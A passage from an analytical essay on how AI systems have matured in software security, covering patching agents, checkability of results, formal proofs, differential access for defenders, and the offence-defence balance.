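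Being built for a narrow task explains less. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the contest's flaws, the specialised patching agent MultiRetrieval did no better than Claude Code, a general coding agent. Both had the same incomplete check, and specialisation did not make up for it.

Easy checking seems to explain which skill people can use early better than it explains which skill scores highest. The agents in BountyBench were far better at patching than at detection, which seems to contradict this account. But somebody has to read every patch, while software can sort even a weak detector's output.

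Checks help only if people run them. TechRadar reports that hundreds of non-working exploits, probably written with AI, appeared after PHP's October patches, and defenders had to spend time testing them.

### Whether proofs could check patches

Mathematical proofs could provide some of the checking that patches lack. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a programmer can write a formal specification of what the code should do, then prove that the code always satisfies it, even in cases nobody thought to test. People have done this for an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols. The method remains uncommon in industry, even for medical devices and aircraft, and Kleppmann attributes this to the work of writing the proofs. He predicts in the paper's title that AI will make the method mainstream.

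Drexler expects the same. In his later essay, he says that models will increasingly write code together with proofs, where "the proof checks or it doesn't", and he compares this to winning or losing a game of Go. In 2019 he had already cited an operating system with provable security guarantees.

The remaining difficulty is specifying what software should do, a problem Drexler himself raises in *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*. One of the wrong patches from the contest stopped an image library from crashing but changed the colours along the edges. A proof that the library never writes outside its memory would not have ruled out that patch. Somebody would also have had to specify the correct colours. Proofs are therefore most promising for memory errors, where a short rule covers a whole class of flaws.

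### What carries over to other fields

If ease of checking results explains much of the order in which these systems matured, the third premise needs a condition. A service is likely to come early in fields where a machine can easily test its results and a failed attempt does little harm. The order may differ where judging the work requires an expert or a slow trial. It may also depend on whether the dangerous task is itself easy to check, as exploit writing is.

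Translation, Drexler's standard example of a service, is a reason not to make too much of automatic checks. Machine translation came into wide use early, even though no program can prove that a translation is right. It had enormous collections of text to learn from, and its users can often tolerate mistakes. Exploit writing had plenty of examples too. According to the post on the "AIpocalypse", models had learned from published contest solutions and research papers. Because cybersecurity has plenty of both checks and training material, we cannot separate their effects by looking at that field alone.

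The balance between attack and defence in software may not hold in other fields either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours offence and that AI may tilt the balance further towards it. The report also warns that AI developed for defence, such as tools that detect software flaws, may speed up offence, and it describes how to steer the balance as an open question.

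### Giving defenders access first

The companies that control the technology may be able to give defenders a lead even if the technology itself doesn't. *Asymmetry by Design* argued for this in June 2025, ten months before Glasswing, calling it "differential access". It sets out three approaches: promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. It also divides defenders into groups, including "keystone defenders" and critical organisations whose security is immature. Glasswing came close to denial by default, with exceptions for about 50 organisations. Its named partners, such as Microsoft and Google, look like keystone defenders. The hospital with the unpatched image server belongs to the second group, and Microsoft's early access helps it only if somebody installs the resulting patches.

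*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection. The theory that more investment eventually favours defence assumes that companies invest, and a company that spends nothing on defence will lose to an attacker who spends something. The patching delays of 2026 support this, although some were due more to caution or a lack of staff than to a refusal to spend.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes the usual argument that attackers have a built-in advantage because one working exploit is enough, repairs are slow, attackers can tolerate failure, and defenders have to keep services running. In contests between AI agents, the difference between getting in and defending was not statistically significant once a successful defence had to keep the service available. This is evidence against an automatic advantage for attack, but it doesn't prove that the sides were equal. Agents in such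 a contest can also change their own machines at once, which removes much of the delay that hurts real defenders.

Some of the policy literature has made defence look more mature than it was. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that "one AI system" identified 77% of the planted flaws in DARPA's contest and patched 61%, but those are the figures DARPA first reported for all seven finalists combined. A government that took them for the work of a single system might well expect too much from buying one. The update does say that the future balance between offence and defence is unclear.

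Early access also creates dependence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, observes that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that others can revoke it. It reports the view of Britain's NCSC that defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries, but adds that the tools remain unreliable and hard to build safely into working systems. A country that relies on a foreign company's model to find software flaws could lose access during a dispute, while attackers keep any open-weight models they have already downloaded.
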